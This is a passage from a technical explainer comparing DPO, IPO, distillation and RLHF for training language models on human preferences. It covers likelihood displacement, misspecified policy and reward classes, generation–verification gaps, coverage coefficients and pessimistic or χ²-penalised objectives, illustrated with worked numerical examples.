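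The problem arises when the labels for a pair are unanimous, even if people disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if 80% of people prefer one answer, a handful of labels may still all agree. Three labels will all favour that answer 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label can't show any disagreement. For datasets with one label per pair, Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the policies that minimise DPO's loss don't depend on $\mu$.

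An unpenalised reward model has the same infinite optimum, but in practice RLHF rarely gets near it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models end up underfitted, partly because developers regularise them, and that the finite rewards keep the policy close to $\mu$. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Its policy stays close to $\mu$ because developers stop training early and take small steps. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after people discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. If a developer relies on this, the length of training, rather than $\beta$, effectively controls the distance from $\mu$, and DPO no longer corresponds exactly to the RLHF solution.

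### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures success. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference in reward is the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to this difference, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4, and certainty makes it infinite. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability itself. An answer's reward is its chance of beating a random answer from the policy that produced the pairs, which we can take to be $\mu$. This reward never exceeds 1, so the penalty on distance from $\mu$ always has some effect.

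To get a loss from this, let

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\mu(y^+\mid x)}{\mu(y^-\mid x)},$$

which is how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. IPO counts each pair in both orders. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$. With the loser first, the sign of $h$ flips and the target is 0. Adding the squared errors gives

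$$\Big(h-\frac1\beta\Big)^2+h^2=2\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant},$$

so the loss for each pair is simply

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, when the pairs are independent samples, fitting individual labels this way leads to the same policy as fitting the true chances of winning.

With $\beta=1$, the target is 0.5, so IPO ends at probabilities of 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44 for A, B and C on the two labels of the ice example. DPO happened to reach the same probabilities after its first step, but it would keep changing them.

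These probabilities also show a weakness of IPO. A beat B in the data, but the policy still gives B almost twice as often as A. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever $\mu$ favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-odds. Here $\mu$ favours B over A by 3 to 1, a log-odds of 1.10, so A overtakes B only if $\beta$ is below about 0.46.

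Fisch and colleagues describe a stranger effect of IPO. Adding a third label, A over C, shrinks A's lead over C from 1 to 0.67, even though the label agrees with the other two and should strengthen the case for A. This happens because IPO's target for every pair is 0.5, so the new label pulls the two answers closer together.

DPO and IPO differ only in the function they apply to $h$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) places both in one family with SLiC-HF, an earlier method whose ranking loss drops to zero once the preferred answer leads by a set amount. Hu and colleagues prove that if a method in a family that includes DPO and IPO improves the policy on prompts where $\mu$ is poor, it must also change the policy on prompts where $\mu$ was already ideal, meaning that the probabilities matched people's preferences. For the ice question, the ideal probabilities would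 be 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C, and with $\beta=1$ DPO would sharpen these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Anyone who mainly wants correct answers would call this sharpening an improvement, so the theorem is an objection only for people who want the policy to reproduce the spread of opinion.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

IPO has another problem that its finite target doesn't fix. It keeps the ratio of two answers' probabilities close to its value under $\mu$, but not the probabilities themselves, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. DPO has the same problem. Suppose people compare only A and B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.034, 0.038 and 0.928, although the second gives C, the false answer, 93% of the time.

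Training on a pair of answers often lowers the probability of the preferred answer, while that of the rejected answer falls faster. This can happen because the answers share parameters in a neural network. If each answer had its own score, training on one pair would always make the preferred answer more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place.

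The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*, and multiplies this by another list that belongs to each token. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list, and every other token that points in that direction gains too. Imagine lists with only one number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is then $-1-(-2)=1$, which is the direction of "Yes". Moving the hidden embedding by 1 has this effect:

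| Token | Its number | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| No | −1 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Never | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

"No" was 6 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 16 times as likely, so the loss has fallen. Real models represent each token with thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues derive the same rule for them.

Fisch and colleagues found that, in a simplified model that ignores word order, the probability moves towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer. If the preferred answer is "water expands as it freezes" and the rejected one is "water shrinks as it freezes", the probability moves towards "expands expands expands expands expands".

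Displacement made two models refuse fewer unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train them to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers per request, and an automatic judge preferred refusals. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training had no other goal, such as keeping the models helpful, that could explain the drop.

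To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each answer, giving $S^+$ for the preferred answer and $S^-$ for the rejected one, and compute

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is an inner product, which is large when the two sums point the same way. (CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity.) They sorted a public dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the preferred answers lost probability, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested, didn't predict displacement.

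Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Filtering discards most of the data, however. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Displacement also occurred with IPO. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training, since DPO often improves models' general abilities.

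### Bringing the reward model back

A third remedy restores the reward model but still avoids reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons. They then train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amounts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\left(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\mu(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

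This is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. If the pairs cover every possible answer, the best policy under this loss is exactly the RLHF solution for $\hat r$. The pairs don't need labels, and the reward model can be larger than the policy because it is used only during training.

The targets are finite because the reward model's scores are finite. For the two labels in the ice example, a reward model with a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ gave neighbouring answers scores 1.63 apart. With $\beta=1$ and the weaker $\mu$, distillation would give probabilities of 0.55 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.13 for C, whereas DPO would end up putting all the probability on A. Unlike IPO, distillation can also set a different target for each pair.

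A poor reward model would still produce a poor policy, so Fisch and colleagues also tried a cautious version with several reward models. At each update, the policy learns from whichever model is closest to its own implicit reward. They also add a penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows as the policy lowers the probability of answers that $\mu$ gives often. This penalty should also limit displacement. The distillation loss can't do that by itself on a small set of pairs, because it too contains only ratios.

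They tested the methods on Reddit summaries, with labels from a reward model that they treated as the truth. This model scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They then selected training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. On dialogue data without this artificial bias, the gain was small. The version with five reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, against 64.2% for DPO. It beat DPO itself by 49.7% to 46.9%, and the rest were ties.

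The evidence for all three remedies still comes from these 2024 tests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tried IPO only on toy problems, and it then did worse than distillation on the biased summaries. The filtering results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO and a modified DPO did better than the original DPO, but they were testing a different fault, a reference policy that prefers the worse answer. Raheja and Pochhi still count displacement among the failures of direct methods. Lambert mentions two further fixes for it, Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, but writes that the exact effect of displacement in practice "is not well known". He considers the choice between these algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

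## When the two learners give the same policy

DPO is derived from RLHF's own formula, and in the ice example both learners return the same policy from the same comparisons, as long as the win rates match the true rewards. With real language models, the results often differ. Swamy and colleagues list academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage methods beat DPO and similar methods. They also prove that two-stage methods shouldn't have this advantage under certain premises, so at least one of those premises must fail in practice.

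### The equivalence and its premises

A model can express only some functions. The *reward class* is the set of rewards a reward model can produce with some setting of its parameters, and the *policy class* is the set of policies a language model can produce. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each learner finds the exact optimum of its objective.
2. The two classes express the same rewards, where the reward that a policy expresses is its log-probability, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$.
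3. The policies that would fit the labels best if any policy were allowed, with and without $\mu$, are in the policy class.

RLHF and DPO return the same policy. To show this, we first set $\beta=1$ and leave out $\mu$. RLHF finds the reward $\hat r$ with the highest Bradley–Terry likelihood, and DPO finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities have the highest likelihood. Both maximise the same quantity over the same set of functions, so $\hat r(y)=\log\hat\pi(y)$. RLHF's second stage then returns the policy proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which is $\hat\pi(y)$.

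With a reference policy, the second stage returns

$$\pi(y)\propto\mu(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)}=\mu(y)\,\hat\pi(y).$$

DPO uses $\log(\pi/\mu)$ as its reward, and the best fit is still $\hat r$, so $\pi$ must again be proportional to $\mu\hat\pi$. The third premise matters here because a language model might be able to represent $\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ separately but not their product. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this premise by defining the second one differently. If the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$, then RLHF's second stage gives DPO's policy, even when neither class contains the right answer.

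The proof holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. It requires a best fit to exist, so it doesn't apply to the two-label ice dataset, which has none. If several fits are equally good, the theorem shows only that both learners have the same set of optimal policies, and two training runs could still end at different policies in that set.

The theorem makes RLHF's practical success puzzling. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it was trained on, and text sampled from the policy adds no new human judgements.

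### When a class is too small

Shi and colleagues keep the first premise, assume unlimited labels, and ask what happens when a class is misspecified. They evaluate a policy by the standard objective, using the true reward instead of the learned one.

| Reward class | Policy class | Which learner does better |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains the best policy | Neither: both find the best policy |
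| Contains the true reward | Too small | RLHF, or a tie |
| Too small | Contains the best policy | DPO, or a tie |
| Too small | Too small | Either; a tie if both classes express the same implicit rewards |

Their examples carry over to the ice question. Suppose A and B are equally good, with a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and $\mu$ gives each answer a third of the time. Suppose also that the policy has only one adjustable number, $\theta$:

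$$\pi_\theta(A)\propto e^{-\theta},\qquad\pi_\theta(B)\propto e^{\theta},\qquad\pi_\theta(C)\propto 1.$$

This policy can't make both A and B more common than C. RLHF learns the true reward and then searches for the best available policy. With $\beta=0.1$, that policy gives one of the two good answers more than 99.9% of the time. DPO stays at $\mu$ because A and B beat C equally often in the labels, so the downward effect on $\theta$ of the labels for A exactly cancels the upward effect of the labels for B. Its policy therefore gives C, the false answer, a third of the time, regardless of $\beta$ or how bad C is. Collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's objective close to the true one.

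Suppose instead that the policy can be anything, but the reward model has to score C halfway between A and B. Since the labels show that A and B are equal, the reward model gives all three answers the same score, and RLHF returns $\mu$. DPO has no separate reward model, so this restriction doesn't affect it. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO policy splits its answers between A and B and almost never gives C.

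When both classes are too small, the result depends on whether RLHF's learned reward or DPO's implicit reward leads to the better policy, which can be a matter of luck. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the policy again has a single parameter $\theta$, and the reward class contains just one function, which wrongly ranks one of the good answers below the bad one. RLHF still scores higher than DPO on the regularised objective (0.73 against 0.67), because the wrong reward favours the other good answer. Examples like this prove that either learner can do better, but they don't show how often each one does.

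For language models, Shi and colleagues think that the policy is more likely to be the limiting factor, because it has to express its preferences one token at a time. Suppose answer A begins with "Water", and B and C both begin with "Ice". To choose the first word well, the policy needs a value for "Ice", which depends on what usually follows. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, that value is

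$$q(\text{Ice})=\log\big[\mu(B\mid\text{Ice})\,e^{1}+\mu(C\mid\text{Ice})\,e^{0}\big].$$

Under the original $\mu$, B follows "Ice" 37.5% of the time and the value is 0.50. If B followed 87.5% of the time, the value would be 0.92, even though people's preferences among the answers were the same. A reward model only has to learn the rewards 2, 1 and 0, while a policy has to learn values that depend on both those rewards and the probabilities under $\mu$. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues could train a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

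Shi and colleagues tested the cases on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. They used an online version of DPO that trains on fresh samples, so this isn't a direct test of ordinary DPO.

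### When the number of comparisons decides the policy

If the policy class is too small, DPO can return a policy worse than its starting point, $\mu$. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case in which DPO makes the best answer less likely and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

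Their example has three answers and the same one-number policy, with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. In the ice example these are the usual rewards of B, A and C. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are $-\beta\theta$, $\beta\theta$ and 0, apart from a shared constant, so each pair of answers calls for a different value of $\beta\theta$:

| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference the policy can express | Value of $\beta\theta$ that fits |
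|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | $-2\beta\theta$ | −0.5 |
| A over C | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | −2 |
| B over C | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | 1 |

No single value fits all three pairs, so DPO has to compromise. Maximum likelihood weights each pair by its number of comparisons, as Pukdee and colleagues showed for ordinary reward models. Gopalan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO, which chooses the implicit reward that minimises

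$$\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\big\|\,p^{\theta}_{ij}\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that $i$ wins, and $p^{\theta}_{ij}$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. They describe this as a projection. The true reward lies outside the set of rewards the policy can express, and DPO picks the nearest point in that set, with the counts determining what "nearest" means.

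Suppose people compare A with B five times, A with C five times and B with C fifty times, and the win rates match the true probabilities. The fifty comparisons dominate, and $\beta\theta$ comes out at 0.40. With equal counts it would be −0.43. For $\beta=1$ and a uniform $\mu$, the policies are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
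| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

With the lopsided counts, every label is correct and B is better than C, but this policy can favour B over C only by making A rarer. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't change the result. RLHF with an accurate reward can't fall below $\mu$ in this way, because $\mu$ is always one of the policies it can choose.

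The failure depends on where the comparisons come from. In this example, if people compared pairs sampled from the uniform $\mu$, the three counts would be about equal and DPO would improve the policy. The risk is greater with datasets that other models generated or that someone assembled for another purpose.

### Repairing DPO with extra variables

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, starts from the observation that RLHF's second stage ignores much of the reward. Close to a uniform $\mu$, changing $\theta$ only trades A against B, so the best $\theta$ depends only on how much better A is than B. Adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B, or any amount to the reward of C, makes no difference. In general, a change $\delta$ to the reward makes no difference near $\mu$ if, for each adjustable parameter of the policy,

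$$\sum_y\mu(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=0,$$

with the gradient taken at $\mu$ and, for several prompts, the sum averaged over them.

AuxDPO adds such a $\delta$ to the implicit reward and fits it together with the policy. In the ice example, it can split the true rewards of A, B and C into two parts:

$$(2,\,1,\,0)=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The policy can express the first part, with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, and $\delta$ accounts for the rest. All three win rates now fit exactly, so the counts no longer matter. The resulting policy gives A 51%, B 19% and C 31%, for an average reward of 1.20. This is higher than DPO's with either set of counts but well below RLHF's 1.42. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO matches RLHF only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to $\mu$, and $\beta=1$ isn't large enough here.

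For language models, AuxDPO gives each response in the training data an extra number and replaces the exact condition on $\delta$ with a penalty. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, where a theory about limited policies predicts the biggest benefit. However, they compared it only with other direct methods, so the experiments don't show whether it matches RLHF on real models. The extra numbers could also help by absorbing mistaken labels that would otherwise change the policy.

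### Learning a simple reward from few labels

Even if both classes are large enough, a learner with limited data may not find the right function in them. Shi and colleagues show this with a task in which the model writes two tokens. Each token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The learner sees $n$ comparisons, and its error is the average squared difference between the true and fitted reward gaps over the pairs in the dataset.

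A reward learner that uses the fact that only $k$ of the $d$ features matter can reduce its error to about $k\log d/n$. For DPO, no estimator can do better than about $d/n$. If $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, then $k\log d$ is about 69, so ignoring constants, DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error. As in the "Ice" example, this is because to choose the first token, the policy has to account for what $\mu$ is likely to write next, which can depend on all $d$ features even if the reward depends on only a few.

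The $k\log d/n$ rate belongs to an estimator that searches for the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. A practical estimator is guaranteed only a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The $d/n$ lower bound for DPO applies once $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage over DPO for the practical estimator, although that estimator may do better than its guarantee. Ordinary reward models don't use either estimator.

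Some evidence suggests that the idea applies to real models. Shi and colleagues cite work in which about 4% to 8% of a pretrained reward model's features were enough for an effective reward. They also trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 real comparisons, and the reward models did better relative to the DPO policies as the data became scarcer.

### A controlled comparison on summaries

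Swamy and colleagues tested whether the gap disappeared when they met the premises of their theorem as closely as possible. They used the Reddit summarisation data and Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained the reward model and the DPO policy on the same comparisons, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. The reward model differed only in its last layer.

They also replaced PPO with a form of *online DPO*, so that a difference in algorithms couldn't explain the results. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest and lowest as a new pair. Both methods therefore used the same loss and settings, and only the pairs differed. GPT-4o then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

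| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the imitation model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The gap remained. The last row is the most surprising, because a reward model trained on the same labels still improved a policy that had already learned from them. Extra training explains little of this improvement, since a second pass of DPO on the smaller model added only 2.5 points, while a round of online DPO added 9.6.

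Swamy and colleagues then examined several explanations. One is that online methods keep the policy closer to $\mu$, but both methods here had the same form of penalty, and methods such as SimPO do well without a reference policy. Another is that additional samples make the optimisation easier even if they contain no new information, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate.

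A third explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the imitation model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still improved the DPO policy, but when it started from the imitation model, it only roughly matched ordinary DPO. This suggests that the source of the comparisons explains part of the gap.

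They did find that ordinary reward models predicted held-out labels better than DPO's implicit reward, with a version of the implicit reward without $\mu$ falling between the two. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many summaries. This helps explain why the two-stage method works better, but not why one of two nearly identical networks learns the same labels better than the other.

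### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues answer that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing the right turn at every junction. Computer scientists call this difference a *generation–verification gap*.

A gap of this kind doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that both learners find the exact best fit. In practice, neural networks tend to find simple functions first, and can often learn them from fewer examples. If the reward is simple, the reward model should find it quickly. RLHF then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. With enough labels, DPO should perform as well as RLHF.

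One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online DPO would lose its advantage wherever judging was as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Online DPO improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point. Second, they scored full-length summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge who knows that summary could copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online DPO brought no improvement, even though the policy hadn't reached its limit, since another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

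The prediction about more labels has less support. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the gap stayed at around 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for DPO to catch up. That may be true, but a constant gap doesn't show that more data would eventually close it.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge the idea that an implicit reward is less accurate because the policy must also learn to generate answers. They prove that a policy can judge answers perfectly while almost never producing a correct one, because the implicit reward depends only on how much the policy changes each answer's probability relative to $\mu$. The policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more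 than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so if $\mu$ gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a policy that judges perfectly may still give one only about once in 45,000.

An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle: find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a one-billion-parameter model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But the model with the implicit reward produced no valid routes when asked to write one.

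Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. An ordinary reward model scores a network's internal summary of the whole answer, so two answers with the same meaning tend to get similar scores. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, and raising it for one answer can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated answers. Implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds of model, so a general weakness at judging answers wouldn't explain the results.

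This explanation could also account for the two tests that seemed to support Swamy and colleagues. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and a score based on shared words favors the word-matching that implicit rewards are good at. But this doesn't rule out a gap between judging and writing. Razin and colleagues measured how well models rank answers, while Swamy and colleagues' main claim is about the quality of the text a policy writes. These can differ, as in the route puzzle, where the model was excellent at judging and useless at writing. A task with long answers and many possible paraphrases, where judging is no easier than writing, would separate the two explanations. Online DPO should still help there if Razin and colleagues are right, but not if Swamy and colleagues are.

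## What the dataset covers and why fresh comparisons help

The quality of the policy $L(D,\mu)$ depends on both which answers people compared and how many comparisons they made. In an earlier example, the reward model scored answers A, B and C correctly but gave a 4 to a false answer full of impressive terminology, called J here to avoid confusion with the dataset $D$. This mistake can happen even when the labels are correct and the model fits them well. Suppose the reward model has learned to count physics terms, and A uses two, B one and C none. Their learned rewards are 2, 1 and 0, which are correct, so more comparisons among the three would never reveal the problem. J uses four terms and gets a 4, although its true value is 0.

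### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how well the answers in $D$ represent those that a policy would give. Most of the theory assumes that people compare pairs sampled from $\mu$, so a policy has poor coverage if it often gives answers that are rare under $\mu$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, written here as

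$$\kappa(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}.$$

The coefficient equals 1 for $\mu$ itself, and higher values mean worse coverage. In the example, $\mu$ gives A, B, C and J with probabilities 0.20, 0.30, 0.49 and 0.01. A policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 5, and one that always answers J has a coefficient of 100.

The coefficient limits how wrong the learned reward can be about a policy. If $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ is the error on answer $y$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

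$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big|\le\sqrt{\kappa(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}.$$

The error of 4 on J adds only $0.01\times16=0.16$ to the average squared error under $\mu$, so the reward model looks accurate on answers drawn from $\mu$. For the policy that always answers J, the limit is $\sqrt{100\times0.16}=4$, which equals the actual error. For the policy that always answers A, the limit is 0.89.

*Global coverage* requires that no policy makes any answer more than $K$ times as likely as $\mu$ does. In the example $K$ must be 100, because some policy always answers J. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) also uses a weaker condition, *local coverage*, which applies this requirement only to policies within a chosen KL divergence of $\mu$. Staying near $\mu$ lowers $K$, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the limit on the divergence rises. With a limit of 0.1, a policy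 can't answer J more than about 8% of the time, so $K$ is 8, but with a limit of 1, $K$ is already about 36.

### What more comparisons guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how fast the error of a fitted reward shrinks. They assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r=\omega^*\cdot\phi$, with bounded weights and features. Let $x_i$ be the difference in features between the two trajectories in comparison $i$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\omega$ satisfy

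$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[(\hat\omega-\omega^*)\cdot x_i\big]^2}\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the typical error in the reward gap over the pairs that people compared. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. But if a feature is the same for both trajectories in every pair, it drops out of the sum, and its weight could be anything. The constant $c$ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because nearly unanimous labels contain little information about how large a gap is.

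Zhu and colleagues construct a case where a good average fit still leads to a bad policy. It has four possible answers, which we can picture as a plain answer, one with an example, one with a disclaimer, and one with both. An example adds 0.1 to the reward and a disclaimer subtracts 1, so the best answer has only an example. All but one of the comparisons are between the two answers with disclaimers, which gives a very precise estimate of the value of an example. The last comparison is between the answer with only a disclaimer and the plain answer. There is a 27% chance that the labeller prefers the disclaimer, and if so, the fitted reward treats disclaimers as good. A policy that maximises this reward then includes a disclaimer and loses about 1 in true reward. The average loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons there are, because only one of them tests the effect of a disclaimer.

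Their remedy is *pessimism*. The learner considers every set of weights $\Theta$ that is plausible given the data, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\omega\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\omega\cdot(\phi-\phi_0)\big].$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the feature vector of a reference answer, in this example the plain answer. The formula needs a reference because comparisons determine only differences. The learner has just one label from which to estimate the value of a disclaimer, so the worst case for a disclaimer is very poor, while all the other labels inform the value of an example. With enough data, the learner picks the best answer even though it was never compared with another answer.

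The guarantee for pessimism requires the comparisons to cover only the best policy, not every policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on pessimism's rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Ouyang and colleagues split rankings of several answers into pairs, and Zhu and colleagues show that this works, although fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently.

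Finding the worst case over all plausible weights is impractical for a neural network. Fisch and colleagues use several reward models as a rough substitute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty on distance from $\mu$ is another, but later work casts doubt on that.

### Over-optimisation and stronger penalties

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton systematically studied the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues had seen in summaries. According to Zhu and colleagues, the study found that the true reward rises and then falls as training continues. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but by 2024 researchers had seen policies trained with it deteriorate in the same way.

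Huang and colleagues ask whether this happens because the comparisons contain too little information or because learning algorithms use them badly. They conclude that the algorithms are at least partly the cause, because a KL penalty is too weak. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, a policy trained with this penalty can make an answer up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under $\mu$. For $R=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, this is about 3,000 times.

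They add a second penalty, the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is $(\kappa(\pi)-1)/2$. This charges the policy directly for poor coverage. The largest possible increase in an answer's probability falls to about $1+R/\beta$ times, or 9 times for the same values. Applied to the learned rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 4 for A, B, C and J, the two penalties give:

| β | Share of J, KL only | True reward, KL only | Share of J, KL and χ² | True reward, KL and χ² |
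|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.13 | 3% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.55 | 5% | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | over 99% | 0.00 | 12% | 1.59 |

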